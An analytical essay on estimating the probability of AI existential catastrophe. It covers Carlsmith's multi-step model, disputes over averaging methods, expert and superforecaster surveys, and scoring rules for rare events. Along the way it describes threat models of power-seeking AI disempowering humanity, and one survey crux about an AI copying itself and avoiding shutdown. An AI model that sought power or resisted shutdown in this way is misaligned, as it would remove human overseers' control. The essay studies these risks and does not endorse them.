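| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
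| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chance that all six happen is the product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. The result follows from the six numbers, but each number is Carlsmith's judgement. He gave only 40 percent to the step about difficulty because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. He gave 40 percent to full disempowerment because a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of everyone losing control for good.

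He includes the last step because he defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures, and he allows that AI systems might conceivably run a good future. If any permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe, that step is certain and the total is 5.4 percent. Neither definition requires extinction.

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps have a large effect on the total. Subtracting ten percentage points from each one lowers the total to 1.6 percent, and adding ten points to each, with the last capped at 100 percent, raises it to 12.7 percent, nearly eight times the lower figure. Few people could say with confidence whether their credence in one of these steps was 55, 65 or 75 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his central estimate varied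 between 1 and 10 percent, partly depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he didn't give new values for the steps. Faster AI progress can't account for the whole change, because even certainty that such systems would be possible by 2070 would have raised the product only to 7.9 percent. If he was still multiplying the steps, he must have raised his probability for at least one later step. Someone who now treats both the systems and the incentives to build them as certain, and keeps his other original values, gets 9.9 percent.

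A group of superforecasters later worked through the same steps and arrived at 1 percent. They gave 25 percent to the trillion-dollar damage, compared with Carlsmith's 65; 5 percent to its growing into disempowerment, compared with his 40; and 40 percent to the disempowerment being a catastrophe, compared with his 95. Comparing the steps is more informative than either total. The two forecasts differ most on whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done enormous harm. They also differ on how bad a future run by AI would be, which is partly a question of values.

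The group's answers for the individual steps also don't multiply to its total. Those three steps alone come to 0.5 percent, so even if the other three were certain, the result would be only half of the stated 1 percent. This can happen when each step's answers are summarised separately, because the product of those summaries can differ from the summary of everyone's totals.

### Whether many steps push the answer down

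In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6 percent. Trump won, and Silver probably erred by neglecting how closely the stages were connected. A candidate who has survived four stages has proved stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the fifth should go up.

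Carlsmith worried about the same error in his own figures. Each figure should assume that the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and judge whether people there would regain control. Forecasters may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and if they do, every extra step lowers the product. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone without a strong incentive built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

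*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* goes further and argues that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but he could have asked what humanity must do to make one extremely unlikely. Nate Soares similarly thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough. If humanity has to get five things right and has an 80 percent chance with each, it has only a 33 percent chance of getting them all right, so the risk is 67 percent. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities will tend to get a low risk from a list of things that must go wrong and a high one from a list of things that must go right.

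In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it depends on. He also redid the argument with three steps (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6 percent) and reworded it in terms of things going well, and the risk still came to about 5 percent. The similar results are weak reassurance, as he more or less conceded, because he was already used to the six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. The better defence of using many steps is that some events need many things to happen. Many outsiders lead early in presidential races and then lose, and a forecaster who ignored the later stages would have overrated most of them.

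In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out the steps but decline to put a probability on them. They describe separate routes to catastrophe, including AI systems with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse and competition that leads companies to deploy unsafe systems, and ask which barriers would have to fail in each. They argue that evidence for one step isn't automatically evidence for the whole route, and that applying a single multiplication to every route would hide the differences between them. Leaving out a probability avoids false precision, but it also leaves open whether the total is closer to 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

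### The same answers, averaged differently

An entrant in an essay contest on AI risk used Carlsmith's steps and got 1.6 percent, which matches the figure from lowering each step by ten points only by coincidence. The entrant surveyed 42 people from Astral Codex Ten and two online forums where people discuss AI risk, and asked for a probability at each step, leaving out whether AGI would be built at all. A program then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or more. The essay concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

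The 1.6 percent is an average of those products, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds and converted back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of the odds multiplied together. This method gives very low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary (arithmetic) mean does. Forecasts of 1 and 50 percent have an arithmetic mean of 25.5 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9 percent.

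Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result, since it breaks up the consistent pessimists who give a high figure at every step. The entrant later worked out the averages without the mixing, which gives four results from one survey:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

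So the same answers can give anything from 1.6 to 17.3 percent, depending mostly on the choice of average.

The arithmetic mean is right when the figures describe different, equally likely ways the world might be, because a person's overall credence is then the average of the possible risks. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the figures are several people's opinions on one question, and it has done well in large tests on past forecasts. The survey collected opinions, but the essay treated them as possible worlds, which makes its headline figure hard to defend.

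The entrant borrowed the method from a 2018 paper about why we see no aliens, where it makes more sense. If a coin toss decided between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of none would still be 50 percent. The average number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding none. With AI, each figure is already a chance, so the arithmetic mean gives the overall chance. The spread still matters, because if most of the overall risk comes from a few very dangerous possibilities, finding out whether one of them is true is very valuable.

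### How one estimate went from 3 to 17 percent

Even a single forecaster's figure can depend more on the method than on the evidence. In 2025 a forum writer published a p(doom) of 3.38 percent, and a year later raised it to 17.42 percent. Both estimates began with Shapira's list of eleven claims, at least one of which must be true for doom to be avoided. The writer's 2025 probabilities for those claims implied a 37.5 percent chance of doom, which seemed far too high. The writer therefore multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave much lower figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem very alarmed.

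By 2026 the eleven claims implied 42.2 percent. With the old multipliers, the final figure would have been 3.8 percent. But the writer now thought the multipliers were a mistake, dropped two of them, and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average that put 60 percent of the weight on their estimate of 0.88 percent. This gave 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22, or 17.42 percent. The estimate rose by 14 points, whereas under the old method the writer's new views about AI would have raised it by about 0.4.

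In 2025 the writer multiplied the probability by three factors, but in Bayes' theorem the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. Applying the same factors to the odds would have given 5.1 percent instead of 3.38 percent. In 2026, a geometric average of the odds with the same 60 and 40 percent weights would have given 4.9 percent instead of 17.42 percent. The writer admitted that the 60 percent weight was largely arbitrary.

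The writer dropped the multiplier for failed prophecies because of another choice of reference class. The writer had come to think that warnings about AI belong with leading experts' warnings that their own field could cause human extinction, not with religious prophecies and the predictions of cranks. The only other case the writer could find was nuclear weapons. This class may be the fairer comparison, but it can't supply a base rate because it has only two cases, and neither has ended.

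### What judgement adds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a subjective probability still needs past cases or a model behind it, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining them. They read the reasons forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risk and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. This finding doesn't settle whether a good record on other questions should make up for speculative reasoning.

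Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that a risk estimate has to allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 2 percent chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the guess about the model. Since a model can't be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong, they conclude that a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice will end up guessing.

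They are right about that, but it applies equally to very low estimates. Anyone who calls the risk negligible because no accepted model predicts a catastrophe is also guessing how likely those models are to have missed something. A reader made a similar point in reply to the essay, asking how its authors can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if the forecasts are as unreliable as they say.

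Ignorance doesn't justify a middling number either. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to give the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure there won't be one, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. A geologist could correct Ed using the record of past eruptions. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligence, so a forecaster who says 5 percent out of modesty may never find out how wrong that figure is.

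Judgement is useful when it accounts for things that a formula leaves out. Carlsmith had general doubts about his own argument, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong and because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both when he chose his figures, though he described the attempt as hazy.

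Forecasters can also use judgement to account for events that no model covers. After the AI security incidents of 2026, the forum writer raised their estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a rogue AI from 20 to 30 percent, because the incidents had given a warning before any catastrophe, and companies and governments had reacted. Someone else could reasonably treat the same incidents as evidence that companies can't control what they build. Both could support their views with facts, but neither could show that the right adjustment was ten points rather than two or thirty.

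## What surveys and tournaments report, and why the answers differ so widely

Because one person's judgement has blind spots that other people may correct, researchers have asked groups of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for their probabilities, sometimes in a short survey and sometimes over months of argument. Typical answers for this century range from 0.12 to 25 percent. Much of that range comes from people answering different questions, but some of it is real disagreement.

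### Two panels and two meanings of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked members how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for different scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

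According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1, 5 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Even the rapid-progress figures are well below Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years, since the median expert gave a much smaller disaster only a 5 percent chance over about 25 years.

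To get an overall probability from these answers, a reader needs the chance of rapid progress. An earlier LEAP question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. They predicted 23 percent, and the institute reported this as the chance they gave the scenario itself. But someone who is certain that opinion will split 23 to 77 has not given rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 post that presented the panel. Anyone who used the 23 percent anyway, and counted everything else as slow progress, would get 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or 3.8 percent by 2100, without good grounds for either step.

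Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, got answers that look far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12 percent, and four other risks also stayed above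 10 percent.

The Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than LEAP's. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. LEAP required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while a catastrophe in the Delphi study didn't have to kill anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. This broad definition makes it less surprising that unemployment and environmental harm were among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent.

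Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top figures as a 20 percent chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That sentence doesn't mention that a large enough financial loss also counts. Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for that probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

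The two panels' views are probably closer than their headline figures. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Together these give roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031, which is within the range of the Delphi answers. The Delphi experts still seem more worried, since 50 deaths is a much easier threshold to reach than a million, but most of the gap between 0.08 and 21.5 percent comes from how the event is defined.

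### The older forecasts

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity worked in teams on 59 questions. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning. They couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. They asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, as the economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

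The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 and 3 percent. For 2030, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01 percent for catastrophe and 0.0001 percent for extinction, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Yet when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 extra researchers on preventing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

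Superforecasters do not always give lower figures than experts. When LEAP asked about AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters doubt that AI will kill a large part of humanity, but they think it will probably do serious harm.

Another group of forecasters with strong records gave a much higher figure for AI takeover. In September 2022, 11 members of the team that Alexander used as his example estimated the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. Samotsvety (2022) reported a combined estimate of 25 percent, from individual answers ranging from 3 to 91.5 percent. A takeover doesn't have to kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38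 percent for extinction, but the difference in definition can hardly explain the whole gap.

Most of Samotsvety's members had read Carlsmith's report, and the team had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Many also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long paid attention to AI risk. The team calculated a separate figure of 14 percent for the five members who weren't deeply involved in the movement before joining the team. Five people are a small sample, and by then they had spent time with worried colleagues. Still, not all forecasters with good records give a figure below 1 percent.

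In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, with 2,778 participants. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Result |
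|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 (team debate, prizes) | 80 superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity / causes extinction | 2100 | Medians 2.13% / 0.38% |
| The same | AI experts | The same | 2100 | Medians 12% / 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 (team survey) | 11 forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI, if no other catastrophe comes first | 2100 | 25%, after dropping the highest and lowest answers |
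| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 (eight weeks of debate) | 11 sceptics / 11 worried participants | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | Medians 0.12% / 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (survey) | 2,778 AI researchers, not all asked every question | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | None, or 100 years | Medians 5% to 10% |
| Delphi study, 2025 (three rounds) | 272 AI risk experts, 34 to 163 for each risk | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | September 2030 | Means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, with no new measures |
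| LEAP, 2026 (survey) | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2100 | Medians 0.08% / 2% if progress is slow, 1% / 10% if rapid |

The tournament and Samotsvety forecasts came before the release of ChatGPT, and the two studies from 2023 came before AI systems could work on their own for hours.

### How the asking changes the answer

Some of the differences come from how organizers choose respondents, phrase questions and collect answers. AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its question. The median was 5 percent for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, and 10 percent for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second version is narrower, so it shouldn't have received the higher probability. No individual contradicted themselves, but the group's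 median doubled when the question described a way for the disaster to happen. Adding a 100-year limit to the first version, which should have lowered the answers if anything, left the median at 5 percent.

The format of a question can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5 percent in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of probabilities. The 750,000-fold difference suggests that many people had no figure in mind until the question prompted one.

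Experts may be less suggestible, but the tournament's background material on AI gave them seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. This may have pulled the experts towards their median of 3 percent, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38 percent. The superforecasters' figure also shifted in a follow-up survey, where their median for AI extinction was 0.225 percent, rising to 1 percent on the assumption that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070.

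Researchers also influence the result by choosing whom to ask. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the Delphi study, about a fifth of the invitees the team could track completed the survey, and other participants had nominated themselves. People worried about AI probably had more reason to take part. The Delphi experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so specialists in each risk supplied its probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may have raised the figures, and that their experts had no proven record as forecasters.

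Specialists are worth surveying because generalists may not know enough to tell one technical risk from another. But someone can choose to study a danger because they already think it is large, and a survey of specialists can't show how much of their concern came before they studied it.

### Eight weeks of argument

Better surveys would not remove all the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't measure how common either view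 is. The project did test whether the gap would persist when both sides had the same question and plenty of time.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because a permanent AI takeover would not count if it left millions of people alive in a rich economy.

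The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the worried participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything they had heard in the project. Lack of effort does not explain the result well, since sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and worried participants 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

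The definition explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 1 percent for the sceptics and 32 percent for the worried. The ratio between the two medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the difference grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. Some sceptics evidently thought that AI might kill most people without killing the rest.

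The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and limited the search to those that would be settled by 2030. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

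Arithmetic explains some of this apparent stubbornness. A person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In an example from the report, a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance gives a warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. The sceptic would go up to about 3.4 percent if the sign appeared and down to about 0.4 percent if it didn't, and the weighted average is 1 percent (0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4). Even if the sceptic thought catastrophe was impossible without the warning sign, seeing it could raise their estimate only to 5 percent, because 0.2 × 5 is 1.

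A sceptic who starts at 0.12 percent could reach 20 percent after a single event only if they had given that event at most a 0.6 percent chance. Such an event might be very persuasive, but it would do little to close the *expected* gap because the sceptic thinks it so unlikely. As the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out in its summary of the project, people would already disagree less if one likely event could settle a large disagreement. Failing to find a better crux therefore doesn't mean that nothing could change the participants' minds by 2030.

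The two sides also tended to care about different evidence. The worried participants cared most about questions on progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for evidence that AI was actually seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies. Neither side expected to learn much from near-term economic effects. For both, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds.

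### Where the worldviews part

Both sides expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

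The two groups also disagreed much less about the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The median answer was 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics. Since the question had both a longer horizon and a broader set of events, it's unclear which of these narrowed the gap. But the result fits with the other answers, in which the sceptics expected the danger to develop over centuries.

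The two groups based their forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim of rapid extinction would therefore need strong evidence. The worried participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

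One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this last difference might come from the dispute itself, because someone who expects a break from the past has to explain how it would happen, while the other side can cite the past as evidence. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the worried side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a reasonable argument for lower estimates, though those records came mostly from questions about the next year or two.

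In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found a similar divide in a survey of 111 AI experts, who tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing the arguments could make people less worried, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read them. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and barely changed their forecasts, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for scepticism.

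*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the longer tournament persuaded the other much either, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed more about the near future. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030 (both dates were too late), a small gap compared with their eightfold difference on extinction.

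### Whether disagreement shows that nobody knows

Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who suspects that some forecasts are marketing, writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". In the same passage, quoted by The Irish Times, she concludes that we can't learn much about the world from them.

The figures set beside her argument are a poor test of it because they cover different periods and events. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. The tournament's figures were 2.1 percent for a catastrophe, defined as killing a tenth of humanity, and 0.38 percent for extinction, both by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, 30.5 percent by 2200 is equivalent to about 15 percent by 2100, so the longer horizon accounts for around half of the apparent gap between 30.5 and 2.1. The difference in definitions may hide some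 of the disagreement, since the nine forecasters would have to give at least as high a figure for the deaths of a tenth of humanity as for the deaths of most of it.

The newspaper also attributed the two low figures to superforecasters and other experts together, but they came from the superforecasters alone. The AI experts in the same tournament gave 12 and 3 percent. Correcting this strengthens Véliz's argument, since it shows people disagreeing about the same event and the same date. The adversarial collaboration strengthens it further. If informed people still differ by more than a hundredfold after eight weeks, the evidence they share doesn't determine the answer, and at least one side must be badly wrong or reasoning from very different assumptions.

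But forecasters can disagree widely even when some of them know a lot, just as a doctor and a faith healer can give a patient very different odds of recovery. With AI catastrophe, nobody has yet shown which side knows more. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", and she would have no grounds for thinking so if none of the forecasts contained any information.

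Agreement among the experts wouldn't be strong evidence either. If they had all copied the 5 percent that appeared four times in the tournament's background material, their forecasts would have matched without being any evidence of the risk. People can also know how two risks compare without knowing the size of either. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and both optimists and pessimists explained that faster change leaves society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference could be roughly right even if both percentages are far off.

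So Véliz is right that the spread is a reason to distrust any single figure, including the low ones. It is a weaker reason to ignore the forecasters' explanations, which show where they disagree and what each would expect to see.

### What an average of the answers means

Averaging works well when people make independent errors about the same thing, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. It is harder to justify when people fall into two camps, with shared assumptions within each. Adding more people from one camp repeats its errors instead of cancelling them.

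The type of average also matters. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while the LEAP and tournament figures are medians, which extreme answers hardly affect. Among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, the final mean was 0.46 percent, nearly four times the median of 0.12 percent. Saeri and colleagues give a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for their highest figure. This interval shows only how precisely they measured the average opinion of people like those on their panel, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

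A "median expert" can also mislead when a survey has several questions, because the median answer to each may come from a different person. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this when it asked how much of the total risk of global catastrophe this century comes from AI. It calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and then took the median, which was 67 percent if progress is rapid and about 30 percent if it is slow.

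The adversarial collaboration shows how little an overall average can mean. The sceptics' highest final estimate was 2 percent and the worried participants' lowest was 2.4 percent. With 11 people on each side, the median of all 22 is therefore 2.2 percent, which none of them gave, and the mean is about 12 percent. If the organisers had invited 20 similar sceptics and two worried people, the median would have been close to 0.12 percent. With two sceptics and 20 worried people, it would have been close to 20 percent. The choice of participants would have changed the result far more than eight weeks of argument did. Rosenberg and colleagues published the two groups' figures separately, which is more informative than any single number between them.

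## Scoring forecasts of rare events that cannot be repeated

When forecasters disagree about an election, anyone can wait for the result and see who did better. It is hard to compare sceptics and worried forecasters of AI catastrophe this way, because the probabilities are small and the event can happen only once.

### Rules that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 10 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, if the day stays dry, and 0.9², or 0.81, if it rains. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −ln 0.9, about 0.105, if the day stays dry, and −ln 0.1, about 2.3, if it rains.

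Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true credence. A rule that penalized the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it would not be proper, because it would reward forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero. Someone who believes that rain has a 10 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, for forecasting 10 percent, but only 0.1 for forecasting zero.

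To see why the Brier score is proper, let *p* be the forecaster's credence and *q* the probability they state. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. For the log score, the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/*q*, which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so forecasters again expect the smallest penalty when they report the probability they believe.

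By the same algebra, if *p* is now the true chance, stating *q* instead adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier penalty and *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) to the expected log penalty.

### What it costs to exaggerate a small risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not rule out inflated estimates of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1 percent chance and another who gives it one in a million. The first could hugely overestimate all rare events and still have the better overall record, because of slightly better answers to everyday questions. They write that "no scoring rule adequately penalizes this type of miscalibration". This claim can be checked with the formulas above.

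| True chance | Stated chance | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |

The Brier score's average penalty for misstating a probability depends only on the size of the error in percentage points. Calling a 1 percent risk 10 percent is therefore penalized no more, on average, than calling an even chance 59 percent. Most people would consider the second error trivial, but the first could change a government's priorities. However, the score penalizes understating a risk just as lightly, so it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate.

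The log score, by contrast, penalizes the tenfold exaggeration more than four times as heavily as the slip from 50 to 59. It also penalizes calling a 10 percent risk 1 percent twice as heavily as the reverse. However small the true risk is, someone who says 10 percent loses at most about 0.105 per question on average, while someone who says zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. So the claim depends on the scoring rule. Someone who cares most about telling 0.1 percent from 1 percent could design a proper rule that gives extra weight to that range.

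Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they infer from the lopsided penalties that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should rationally report its higher end. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent minimises their expected log penalty by reporting the mean, 5.05 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward the mean, and suggest that the median might be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. But 5.05 percent is this person's overall credence, so reporting it isn't exaggeration, even though it is about 50 times the lower possibility.

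### How many events a test needs

A difference in expected scores is useful only if there are enough events to detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F reports each probability correctly, and G does the same except that it reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under the log rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

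Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events, and luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, because their forecasts would be identical on 99 percent of them. A similar approximation then gives roughly 100,000 questions under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent, so a tournament limited to such events could identify G as the worse forecaster with about 1,000 questions. That would be difficult but possible for events such as extreme weather or equipment failures, whereas nobody could assemble 1,000 comparable questions about AI catastrophes and wait for the answers.

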